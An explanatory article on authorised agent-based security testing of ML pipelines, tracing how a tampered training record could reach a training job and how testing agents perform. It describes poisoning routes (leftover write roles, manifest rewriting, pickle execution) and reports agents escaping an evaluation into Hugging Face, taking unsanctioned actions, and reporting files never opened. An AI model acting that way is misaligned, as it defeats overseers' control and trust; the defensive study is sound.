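# Automated agent testing of machine-learning pipelines: what it can show about tampered training data

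## The route from a stored record to a training job

A machine-learning pipeline is the set of systems that carry data from its source, through storage, labelling and filtering, into a training job. A training job is one run of the program that reads the data and updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Someone who can change the data along the way may therefore be able to change the model. Data poisoning means putting harmful records into training data to change a model's behaviour, and a person can do this whether or not they break into a system.

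Most of a pipeline is ordinary computing infrastructure, such as storage, accounts, services, signatures and credentials. Security testers have long attacked such infrastructure with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does, and AI agents now do some of that work. A testing agent is a language model that chooses and runs security tests through tools, reads the results and decides what to try next. It gives the owner a list of the weaknesses it found, which may be empty. The owner then has to work out whether a tampered sample could end up in training. A tampered sample is a training record or label that someone added or changed without authorisation.

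### An example pipeline

A hypothetical company sells home routers and wants a language model to answer its customers' questions. It starts from an existing model and trains it further on threads from its public support forum. The record traced in this section is a forum exchange in which a customer writes that her router restarts every night and another customer tells her to update the firmware.

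A program called the collector copies new threads each night into a storage bucket, a named container for files on a cloud provider's machines. The annotation tool, a web application, shows the record to a contractor, who marks the answer as correct, and the tool saves this label to the bucket. A scheduled job called the filter then removes duplicates, spam and answers marked as wrong, and copies the rest into a folder of clean records. On Fridays, a release job mixes records from this folder with pages from the product manuals in fixed proportions. It publishes the result as a numbered dataset version through a registry, a service that stores named versions of datasets, software or models and supplies them to other systems. The training job requests a version from the registry by number and works through the files in batches, small groups of records that it processes together before it adjusts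 the weights.

| Step | What happens to the record | Identity that acts | What that identity may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Two customers write a question and an answer | Forum accounts | Their own posts |
| Storage bucket | The collector copies the thread | Collector's service account | The raw folder |
| Annotation tool | A contractor marks the answer as correct | Contractor's account, then the tool's service account | Labels |
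| Filter | The record passes the checks | Filter's service account | The clean folder |
| Dataset version | The release job includes the record | Release job's service account | Versions in the registry |
| Training job | The job reads the record in a batch | Training job's service account | Saved copies of the model, no data |

A data engineer can also change every folder in the bucket, including the one that holds the registry's files, because someone has to make repairs when a job fails overnight.

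An identity is the account, human or software, under which an action takes place. A secret is a password, key or token that lets a person or program act under an identity. The bucket will usually give anyone with a copy of the collector's key the same access as the collector. According to *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the platforms that companies use to run machine learning, IBM's X-Force security group found that adversaries who already had valid credentials could poison training data on several widely used commercial platforms.

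The files are artifacts, which are any stored files or bundles that the pipeline uses, such as a dataset version or a saved model. A digest is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes with a cryptographic hash. Changing one letter of the firmware answer changes the digest. When the release job publishes a version, it also writes a manifest, a list of the files with the digest of each. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), repeats for training data the standard advice to store digests safely and check them regularly. But a matching digest shows only that the bytes are the same as when the digest was computed. If a thief alters the record on Thursday, Friday's manifest holds the digest of the altered text, and every later check passes.

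### The reachability claim and its four stages

The reachability claim is that a given actor can get a tampered sample into a batch that a training job reads. It may be true of the data engineer but not of a contractor, so a test that starts from the engineer's account provides little evidence about whether a contractor could do the same.

A tampered sample must pass four stages:

1. Write: the pipeline stores the record or label.
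2. Acceptance: it survives validation and filtering.
3. Selection: it enters the dataset version and the mixture that the training job uses.
4. Loading: a training job reads it.

Suppose a thief with the collector's key replaces the firmware answer with bad advice. The write succeeds when the bucket stores the new text, but the record may still never reach training. The contractor may mark it as wrong, in which case the filter drops it. If the contractor lets it through, it goes into the clean folder, but the release job takes only half of the clean forum records into each version and may leave this one out. If the record does enter version 12, the training job's settings may still specify version 11. Even with the right version, the job may stop before it reads that file.

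Someone who tampers with the data late in the process faces fewer of these obstacles. If the data engineer edits the record inside a published version, the filter has already run and the release job has made its selection, so loading is the only obstacle left. OWASP makes the same point about adding noise to untrusted data to break up hidden triggers, which does nothing against someone who can access the data after the noise is added. A training job that compares each file with the manifest will reject the edited one, unless the engineer can also rewrite the manifest.

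The stages form a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(reach) = P(write) × P(acceptance, given write) × P(selection, given acceptance) × P(loading, given selection)

Suppose the thief can always write a record, the filter passes 60% of what the thief writes, the release job picks half of that, and the training job processes 90% of its files. These numbers, like the company, are invented. One tampered record then reaches training with probability 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. But the claim requires only one record to arrive, and the thief can write ten. If the ten records' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. They probably aren't independent, because a filter that catches one piece of bad advice is likely to catch similar ones. If the filter passes or drops all ten together, the chance falls to about 60%, because extra copies don't improve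 the odds of getting past it.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe much the same chain from the attacker's side. Someone who poisons public data, a method they call "spray and pray", cannot control whether the data survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it influences the model as intended. The reachability claim covers filtering and selection but not influence, because it is true once the batch contains the sample, even if the model learns nothing from it. Reaching the batch still matters, given the finding that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant hidden behaviour. A tester can check whether a record gets that far by using a harmless marked record instead of a poisoned one.

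### Integrity is a separate question from secrecy

Information security distinguishes reading data from changing it. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction. The reachability claim concerns only part of integrity. Deleting half the forum records, for example, would breach integrity and might well skew the model, but the claim does not cover it because it puts no tampered sample into a batch.

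Suppose a test shows that a contractor's account can download the entire bucket. This is a serious finding because the files contain customers' names, but it does not show that the contractor can change them, since storage services can grant read and write permission separately. Partly for this reason, OWASP lists data leaks and data poisoning as different threats. It gives the example of application engineers who may need to work with the training data but do not need to change it.

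Read access can help an attacker indirectly. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone who knows how the filter works can design data that gets past it. In the formula, this raises the probability of acceptance but not the probability of writing, so if the probability of writing is zero, the product is still zero. A readable file might also contain a secret that grants write access. In that case, the result counts as an integrity finding only after the tester has used the secret to make a harmless change within the agreed limits.

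Banerjee and Aarne think integrity has had too little attention. A report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights provides a reference framework for secrecy, but they know of no equivalent for integrity.

### What an infrastructure test includes and leaves out

Testing the router company's pipeline as infrastructure means finding out who can change what, through which service and under which identity, and whether any later step would stop the change. The test covers the bucket's permissions, the contractors' accounts, the registry, the manifest check and the secrets each job carries. It also covers the filter's code, because someone who can replace the filter doesn't need to craft records that get past it. OWASP adds that someone could alter data outside the bucket, either in transit, at a supplier, or where a running product collects it.

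All of this is familiar, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI on that basis. NIST's *Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project previously named for "Securing AI Systems", covers training data, test data and model weights.

The trained model is out of scope, so nobody prompts it, inspects its weights or measures whether a bad record changed it. An infrastructure test can establish that the filter ran on every record and that a contractor cannot switch it off, but not how well the filter detects cleverly written poison. A hostile customer who posts bad advice on the public forum is poisoning the data without any tampering, because the collector has permission to copy the post.

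*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects to stopping at this point. It argues that testing only the infrastructure of such a system is half the job, because an adversary might also influence how the model behaves. That seems right for a deployed system as a whole. The objection is weaker against the reachability claim, which covers only what happens before the model changes, but it applies fully to anyone who concludes from an infrastructure test that the model itself is sound.

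### Four kinds of test

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest test. A scanner identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known weaknesses. At the router company, it might report that the annotation tool is two versions out of date. NIST, in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), says that scans mainly find "surface" vulnerabilities, weaknesses that exist in isolation. Several low-risk weaknesses can add up to a serious one, and a scanner that rates each as low may leave the assessor "falsely confident". The guide's complaints about particular tools may be out of date, but the same problem could arise in the example pipeline. Suppose the annotation tool's service account can still write to the clean folder, a leftover from a migration, and contractors can see that account's key on a settings page. A scanner could miss both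 weaknesses or rate both as minor, even though together they let a contractor bypass the filter.

A penetration test looks for such combinations by having testers actively try to defeat a system's security under agreed rules. According to NIST's later catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), this goes beyond automated scanning because the testers establish whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, though they work within limits of time, resources and skill. NIST describes a red-team exercise as an extension of this to the organisation and its defences. The team may telephone the data engineer and ask for a password, and the results include whether anybody at the company noticed.

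A test of the model's behaviour starts at the other end, with the tester sending prompts to the trained model and examining the answers. If the router assistant gives strange advice, the tester learns something about the model but very little about how the advice got there. Ordinary answers are weak evidence too, because a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off) doesn't show until someone supplies that input. OWASP warns that testing with normal cases can miss backdoors.

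Much of what is called "AI red teaming" is behavioural testing of this kind, so a company that reports having "red-teamed" its model may never have examined its storage bucket. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the practice for concentrating too heavily on model-specific behaviour. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating it as a specialised branch of the older discipline of cyber red-teaming, partly so that AI red teams also examine the components that are not AI.

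### Two phases of an attack, and two teams

Banerjee and Aarne divide a typical attack on integrity into two phases. The attacker first compromises the infrastructure through network intrusion, stolen credentials or insider access, then exploits the learning process to make the model perform worse or behave in ways that serve the attacker. They make an exception for poisoning public data sets that a developer will collect anyway, which requires no compromise of infrastructure.

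They recommend that the US government fund exercises against both phases, with separate teams, because few people have the skills for both. Conventional red teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but typically lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may lack the operational skill of a state intelligence service. Teams from the intelligence agencies would therefore try to gain access to data repositories, computing clusters and development pipelines. Specialist security firms would start from various assumed levels of access and try to corrupt a model. The firms would work on dedicated test systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it. Banerjee and Aarne have doubts about whether such test systems are realistic enough.

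The division makes sense for staffing, but it can leave the steps between the two teams' work untested. An infrastructure team could stop once it has write access to the repository, and a machine-learning team could begin with poisoned records already in the training set. Both would have done their jobs without finding out whether a record written with that access passes the filter, enters the version and is read by the training job. Any such programme needs to make a team responsible for acceptance, selection and loading. These steps are closer to the infrastructure team's skills because they mostly involve jobs, permissions and versions.

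Banerjee and Aarne propose teams of experts for all of this work. They do not propose testing agents.

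## How a testing agent works and how well it performs

The language model in a testing agent can only read and write text, so it depends on a harness. The harness is ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, enforces scope, keeps logs and checks findings. For example, when the model writes a request to list the files in a bucket, the harness checks whether the request is allowed, runs it if so, and returns the output as text.

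### One test at the router company

Suppose the router company wants to know whether a contractor could get a record past the filter. It signs an authorisation that covers only the annotation tool and the storage bucket, and gives the agent an ordinary contractor's account. The agent first lists the pages, services and folders visible to this account. Its model then hypothesises that the annotation tool's service account may have more access than it needs. The agent tries to read the service account's permissions, but the bucket denies the request. It searches the tool's settings pages instead and finds the service account's key.

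A human tester would probably call the client at this point. Similarly, the harness withholds the key until someone at the company approves using it to write one harmless file to the clean folder. The harness then writes the file, and a separate program confirms that it arrived and deletes it before Friday's release.

| Step | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and starting access | Reads them as text | Holds the list of permitted systems and supplies the account |
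| Inventory | Chooses where to look | Runs the listing tools |
| Hypothesis | Proposes a weakness | Logs the proposal |
| Tool call | Writes the request | Runs or refuses it, according to scope and budget |
| Reading the result | Interprets the output | Stores the raw output |
| Next choice | Continues, changes approach or stops | Ends the run at a limit of time or money |
| Validation | Supplies the steps to repeat | Repeats them in a separate program |
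| Report | Drafts the explanation | Attaches the evidence and marks what remains unproven |

Products differ in the details, but nothing the model writes should be able to change the scope, the budget or the log.

The model also works from a limited amount of text, its context window, which has to hold the instructions, the tool output and whatever the model has written so far. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a run of their own testing platform in which the agent exceeded this limit and confidently described files it had never opened. In their example calculation, the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 12,000 reserved for standing instructions, and each phase of the test adds 28,000. The remaining 188,000 tokens hold fewer than seven phases before the oldest evidence drops out. Their remedy is to give each phase to a short-lived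 agent that stores the raw evidence in files and passes on a summary. With summaries of 1,500 tokens, the same window holds about 125 phases. A summary can leave out a permission that matters later, so the raw output needs to stay available.

A fixed scanner has none of these problems, because it runs the same checks in the same order whatever it finds. Noumi and colleagues propose a number for the difference:

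α = I(P; O) / H(P)

H(P) is the uncertainty about which sequence of actions a system will carry out, and I(P; O) is how much knowing what the system observed reduces that uncertainty. A scanner with a fixed sequence has no such uncertainty, and its α is defined as 0. If the observations completely determine the plan, α is 1. An agent will usually fall in between, because language models choose their words partly at random. It may connect the key to the leftover permission in one run and miss the connection in the next, even if the pipeline hasn't changed, whereas a scanner misses the same things every time.

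### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, provides the best comparison between agents and human testers. It used the working computer science network of a large university, with about 8,000 hosts (machines with a network address) in 12 subnets. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each, gave them student-level accounts and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The agents, which included the researchers' own ARTEMIS, got the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals. A supervising model in ARTEMIS assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a triage module checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it.

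ARTEMIS ran in two versions for 16 hours each, of which the researchers scored the first ten. The version with several supervising models came second overall. Lin and colleagues give the share of valid reports as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Tester | Reports | Valid | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 | 25.4 to 111.4 each |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
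| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |

About a third of the agents' reports were false (14 of 41), against about 3% of the professionals'. The scoring formula rewards severe and technically difficult findings but doesn't subtract points for false reports, which somewhat favors the agents. The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version, which uses GPT-5, ranked in the middle of the field. The version that ranked second cost $59 an hour.

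The professionals' 69 valid reports covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities, and nobody found more than 13 of them. Most appeared in only one or two people's reports. On a network of this size, a single tester, whether human or agent, finds only a fraction of the vulnerabilities.

Agents and humans missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control device that they operated through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, struggled with the page and reported minor faults in the same device instead. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that defeated all the professionals, who gave up when their browsers would not load its page because of its outdated encryption. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

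How a tester follows up on a weakness is the habit that matters most for tampered data. The best professionals tended to use each weakness to probe further, while ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. An agent that moves on this way at the router company will report that it can write to the bucket, but won't examine how data is accepted, selected and loaded.

Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and a third stalled while exploring the network. The owner would have received an empty list of findings from each of them, so an empty list counts as a clean result only if the log shows that the test ran to completion.

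Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, that ten hours is short for a penetration test, and that the sample is too small for statistical tests. The models also date from 2025, and their successors are considerably stronger.

### From a model's report to a validated finding

One of ARTEMIS's false reports shows why a model's report is weak evidence. The agent tried default passwords on a web page, received the status code for a successful request and reported that it had logged in. In fact, the server had sent it back to the login page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded. Anyone looking at a screen would have seen this. A second model that reads only the same status code could easily repeat the mistake, and false reports did get past ARTEMIS's triage module.

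Noumi and colleagues explain when a second check helps in scoring attacks on models, and the same arithmetic applies to other checks. A check's likelihood ratio is the probability that it passes a true finding divided by the probability that it passes a false one. A check that passes 90% of true findings and 10% of false ones has a ratio of 9. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS produced six true reports for every five false ones. After one such check the odds would be 54 to 5, so about 92% of the surviving reports would be true. A second check with the same ratio would raise this to 99% if its errors were independent of the first one's, but the figure would stay at 92% if both checks made the same errors.

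A separate program that replays the recorded steps is likely to make different mistakes from the model. The program opens a fresh session with the contractor's account, repeats the steps and looks for a predefined result. For a login, this might be a page that only a logged-in user can open. *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting*, a 2026 article in The Hacker News about a product from the security company Pentera, describes a harness that attaches a replayable script to every finding. The owner can rerun the script after the repair to see whether the weakness is gone.

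The most convincing proof of an integrity weakness is a harmless change, such as adding a test file to the clean folder. If the file arrives, the service account can write there. A list of permissions is weaker evidence, because it may show that the account has write access even though some other rule blocks the write.

Only someone who knows the business can say whether a permission is a weakness or part of the job. A replay would confirm that the data engineer can change every folder in the bucket, for example, but it would not show that the company granted that access on purpose.

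Requiring proof for every finding can reduce how much of an application a testing agent covers. In *Why your agentic AI pentester is probably just a fancy scanner*, Ridge Security, which sells a testing agent, compared two other tools on the same application. One produced 27 findings, 17 of them without a demonstrated attack. The other produced six, all with evidence, but by Ridge's estimate it left about 95% of the application unexplored. Ridge goes too far in calling the 17 unproven findings hallucinations, since a finding without proof may still be true. Its counts may also be biased because it competes with both tools.

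Unproven findings therefore need their own category, and so do checks that could not be completed. Noumi and colleagues warn that recording an attack as failed when the checker could not evaluate its outcome biases every figure calculated afterwards. For example, if a replay at the router company times out because the nightly filter has locked the folder, it would be wrong to record the result as "not vulnerable".

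### Simulated networks, April to December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced models, tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

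Ten attempts is a small sample. In *Benchmarking self hosted LLMs for offensive security*, the security firm TrustedSec explains that it ran each of its tests 100 times because pass rates of 10% and 30% on ten runs differ by only two passes. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time.

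The more serious limit is that, according to AISI, its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded in May that the results did not show how agents would perform against defended enterprise systems.

AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, a difference that chance cannot explain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost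 $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The earlier objection applies only partly to Zero Energy, whose machines ran automated protection. But it had no security staff to detect and respond to an attack, and the models ran with their safeguards switched off. A misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, although the models still had no login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

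The absence of defenders matters less in an authorised test than in a forecast of real attacks, because the owner can tell the security team to let the agent continue, as the university did. The narrow goal matters more, because the agent in Zero Energy only had to recover one particular secret. A program can check whether the secret is correct, so the success rate is reliable, but it does not measure how many other weaknesses the agent missed or how many false ones it would have reported.

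### How much of the performance comes from the harness

The same model can do well or badly depending on its harness. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. The model also matters, because ARTEMIS scored 95.2 with a different set of models. On Cybench, a set of short security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A good harness seems to help mainly with long tasks, where the agent must track many machines. This supports the suggestion in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 papers, that contest-style puzzles may not fully represent real penetration testing.

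A widely quoted comparison of eight models changed only the model, so it can't show that performance depends far more on the system around the model (the harness) than on the model itself. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* reports that conclusion using data from Ridge Security, which sells the harness it used to run 96 tests against deliberately vulnerable targets. Grok 4.5 reached 77% coverage, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 63% at $217 a run, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 52% at about $5.42.

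To measure how much the harness contributes to performance, an experimenter has to keep the model the same. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) complain that recent papers often change both at once. To provide a baseline for specialised systems, they ran three ordinary coding agents on a benchmark of 104 tasks with the same GPT-5 model, budget and scoring rule. An owner choosing a testing agent could ask its vendor for the same comparison.

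### From office networks to a training pipeline

The evaluations above suggest that current agents can find weaknesses and combine them, and most of a pipeline is the kind of infrastructure these agents already attack. However, none of the evaluations tested whether an agent could follow a record from storage into a training job. The success rates may not carry over either, because pipelines differ from the tested networks in ways that directly affect an agent.

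The most obvious difference is in permissions. Zero Energy ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, with no cloud identity provider, which AISI calls unusual today. At the router company, nearly everything depends on which cloud account may write to which folder. An agent that excels at taking over Windows servers may or may not be good at working out such rules.

Batch jobs delay test results. If the agent changes a record on Monday, the release job will not select or drop it until Friday. Codex ended its work on the university network in under 20 minutes, and even a 42-hour run would end before Friday. The harness therefore has to save the test's state, wait for the job to run and then resume the test.

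Labelling tools are also awkward for agents to test because they are graphical. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, though newer models may handle them better. Many companies also write their own labelling tools. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* describes research in which many models relied heavily on recognition instead of the methodical exploration that human testers learn. If that is right, agents may do worse on an in-house tool unlike anything in their training data.

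Success on the benchmarks also differs from success at tampering with data. An agent completes "The Last Ones" by taking over the whole network, while tampering may require much less, perhaps only a contractor's ability to change a label after its review. A severity scale based on control of machines could rate that ability as minor. The owner should therefore state the goal as a reachability claim and ask the agent whether a contractor's change can get into a dataset version.

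*AttackPilot* shows how much easier the work is when someone has laid out the task in advance. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built this agent to run inference attacks, which query a finished model to learn about its training data or copy its behaviour. They tested it on 20 small image models behind web services. With GPT-4o it completed every applicable attack in every run, at an average cost of $0.627, while a general research agent with the same resources completed 26.3%. In attacks that guess whether a given image was in the training data, it was on average 1% less accurate than a human expert. But the researchers had supplied the attack scripts, the candidate datasets and detailed guidelines for each step. The attacks also concern secrecy, so they don't show who could have changed the training data.

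An owner can still use the method by giving the agent a map of the pipeline and a list of permissions to check. Lin and colleagues similarly gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities that humans had found and it had missed. ARTEMIS then found each one at least once, which suggests that it had trouble recognising where to look rather than carrying out the attack. A company testing its own pipeline can give such hints, but it will learn less about what an outsider would discover.

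### Running an agent on live systems

A test can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. Heavy scanning can slow a network as badly as a denial-of-service attack, and some database tests delete or change records. In a training pipeline, a test record left behind can also be used to train a model. Testing a copy of the pipeline avoids these problems, but the copy may lack the leftover permission that makes the real pipeline vulnerable. If the test has to run on the real pipeline, the harness can restrict writes to named locations, save the original of anything it changes and restore it afterwards.

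Credentials are a risk because a testing agent is meant to find them. It may find a working key to a system that the authorisation does not mention, and it may copy that key into a log or send it to the company that runs the model. The harness can replace keys with placeholders before text reaches the model, and apply the owner's rules about which keys the agent may use.

Code must check that each request is in scope before it is sent, including requests that another service redirects, because telling an agent to stay in scope is not enough. Noumi and colleagues argue that a prompt is only a request to the model and does not filter what the system executes. The text an agent reads may also contain instructions from someone else, an attack known as prompt injection. At the router company, an agent that inspects the bucket will read posts by any customer who uses the forum.

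Even specialists have trouble keeping agents within bounds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. AISI disclosed unsanctioned agent behaviour in one of its own routine exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs. It also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. On this evidence, more capable models are not more restrained, and most benchmarks do not measure restraint. One exception is a small pilot in Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, which scores four models on what they find and on whether they keep a simulated business running.

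In addition to safeguards in code, Lin and colleagues had a researcher watch every agent throughout, and the university's IT department separately monitored the network. They could stop a test by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. Systems not on the approved list, including those of cloud providers, were off limits. The researchers observed no unsafe or out-of-scope action. But constant supervision is hard to keep up over a 42-hour run, and reviewers who must approve every request soon stop reading the requests carefully. It makes more sense to let the harness handle routine requests and save human approval for writes, newly found keys and anything the agent cannot undo.

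## Dataset storage and data processing

A tampered sample must first get into storage, so a test of the router company's bucket starts by finding out which identities can write to it. The agent looks for any beyond the five the company would name: the collector, the annotation tool, the filter, the release job and the data engineer.

### Effective write permission

An account's effective write permission covers the files it can change after the storage service has applied every rule. Cloud platforms keep these rules in several places. An account has its own permissions and inherits others from its groups. It may also be able to temporarily take on a role, which is a set of permissions that several accounts can use. The bucket has its own policy, which can also grant or refuse access. On the large cloud platforms, an explicit refusal overrides every grant.

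The agent lists the accounts, groups, roles and policies, then combines them:

W(i) = the union of G(r) \ D(r) over every r in R(i)

R(i) contains the identity i and every role it can take on, directly or through another role. G(r) is the set of files that some rule lets r write, D(r) is the set that some rule forbids r from writing, and the backslash means "without". The formula takes the union because i can write a file if any member of R(i) can.

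Suppose the company also employs support analysts, who count complaints in the forum data. Four rules matter for them:

| Rule | Who it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst group's policy | Support analysts | Read the raw and clean folders |
| Role-switching rule | Support analysts | Take on the "rerun" role |
| Rerun role's policy | Anyone using the role | Read the raw folder, write to the clean folder |
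| Bucket policy | Everyone except the release job and the data engineer | No writes to published versions |

The analyst group's policy grants only read access to the data, but analysts can also use the rerun role, which can write to the clean folder. Someone created the role so that analysts could restart a failed filter job, and that job writes its output there. R(analyst) therefore contains both the rerun role and the analyst's account, which can't write anything on its own. The bucket policy denies changes only to published versions, so an analyst can put a record in the clean folder without passing it through the filter. With the invented probabilities from the example pipeline, such a record reaches training with probability 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with 0.27 for one that has to pass the filter.

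So far the agent has only calculated this result, and it may have misread a rule. To confirm the result, the agent takes on the rerun role and saves a harmless file, with the same approval and independent check as in the earlier test of the annotation tool. The file must go where the release job will ignore it but where the same rules apply as for the real records. Saving it in a test folder with its own permissions would not show whether the result holds for the clean folder.

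A successful write shows only that the agent could perform that particular operation. Some storage services have separate permissions for adding and replacing files, so the agent should also try to replace its own test file. A refused write is harder to interpret because the rule may depend on the network address, the time or the file's name. For example, an analyst whose write was refused in the test might succeed from the office network.

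An account can also gain write access in ways that no policy lists as write permission. If it can edit the bucket policy, it can grant itself access, and if it can manage group membership, it can add itself to a group with write access. The annotation tool may also issue temporary upload links that work for anyone who has them. An agent might do better here than a program that only evaluates policies, because it can read the tool's documentation and settings pages and notice that such links exist.

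### Controls on stored files

Most standard controls help a company detect or undo a bad write but don't prevent one. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when, and keeping earlier versions of data and models so that a company can restore them. To test the change log, the agent compares the entry for its own approved write with what it did, then tries to delete the entry. If the log records only the rerun role, the company will know that an analyst changed the file but not which one.

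AWS also recommends encryption as a defence against access that could lead to poisoning. Encryption helps if someone steals a disk or intercepts traffic. It does little against a thief with the collector's credentials, because the storage service encrypts and decrypts data automatically for any account permitted to use the encryption key, and the collector needs that permission to work.

Versioning keeps the old copy of a file whenever someone saves a new one. The agent overwrites its own test file, retrieves the earlier copy, then tries to delete that copy and switch versioning off. If either attempt succeeds, the company cannot count on getting its original data back. Even when versioning works, a program that requests a file by name normally receives the newest copy, so a tampered record can enter Friday's dataset version before anyone restores the old one.

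Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. It suits published dataset versions because nobody should need to edit them. The agent locks a test file for one day, since a longer lock could leave the file there for years, and tries to replace, delete and unlock it from the data engineer's account. Some services let certain administrators lift the lock early. Amazon's service locks individual versions of a file, so the original survives, but an account with write permission can still save a newer version under the same name. The test should therefore end by reading the file exactly as the training job does, to see which version is returned. Like a manifest, a lock does not protect against changes made before it was created.

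Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author accepts it. The agent proposes a harmless change and tries to approve it from the same account. It then gets a colleague's approval and tries to alter the approved change. Finally, it tries to write to the bucket without going through the approval system. This last attempt is the most likely to succeed at the router company, because the data engineer needs direct access for overnight repairs. The company also has to exempt the collector from approval, because nobody will read thousands of forum threads a night, and a second person who approves a large change may not have read the records in it.

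A re-hashing job periodically recomputes the digest of every file and raises an alarm if one differs from the manifest. To test this, the agent changes a file in a practice version and waits for the alarm. It then changes the file again and also tries to replace the file's digest in the manifest. If it succeeds, the check will pass, and the manifest offers no protection against the identity the agent is using. At the router company, the data engineer could do this because they can change the registry's files as well as the data. The manifest therefore needs to be in a separate account that no one who edits the data can write to, or to have a signature that they cannot produce.

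Re-hashing also leaves gaps between checks. If someone alters a file for d hours and then restores it, and re-hashing runs every T hours, the chance that a check catches the change is d/T, assuming d is smaller than T and the timing is random. For a six-hour change, that is about 4% (6/168) with weekly checks and 25% with daily checks. Someone who knows the schedule can avoid detection by making the change between checks. Checking each file as the training job reads it closes this gap because the check then covers the data that training uses.

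Companies with large datasets may be tempted to re-hash only a sample of the files. If someone has altered five files and each run checks a random tenth of the dataset, a run finds at least one altered file with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If only one file has been altered, the probability is 10%.

### Data that runs as code

Files in a dataset can cause the processing workers, the programs that open, convert and filter them, to run code or open other files. The controls above treat records only as passive data. Some datasets come with a loader, a small program that the worker runs to read them. Python's pickle format stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can run any code. Other formats let one file refer to another, so an uploader can choose which file the worker opens. A configuration file may contain a template with placeholders, and a worker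 that doesn't handle the template safely will execute code inserted in a placeholder.

Suppose the router company's filter has a flaw of this kind. A thief with the collector's key can write only to the raw folder. But when the filter opens the thief's file, the code in it runs under the filter's service account, which can write to the clean folder. In the formula, R(collector) now includes the filter, although no policy mentions such a role. The thief can also skip the acceptance stage, because the code runs inside the program that performs it. The security company Elastic points out that the activity may also appear to come from a legitimate service account, and in this case the filter would be listed in the change log.

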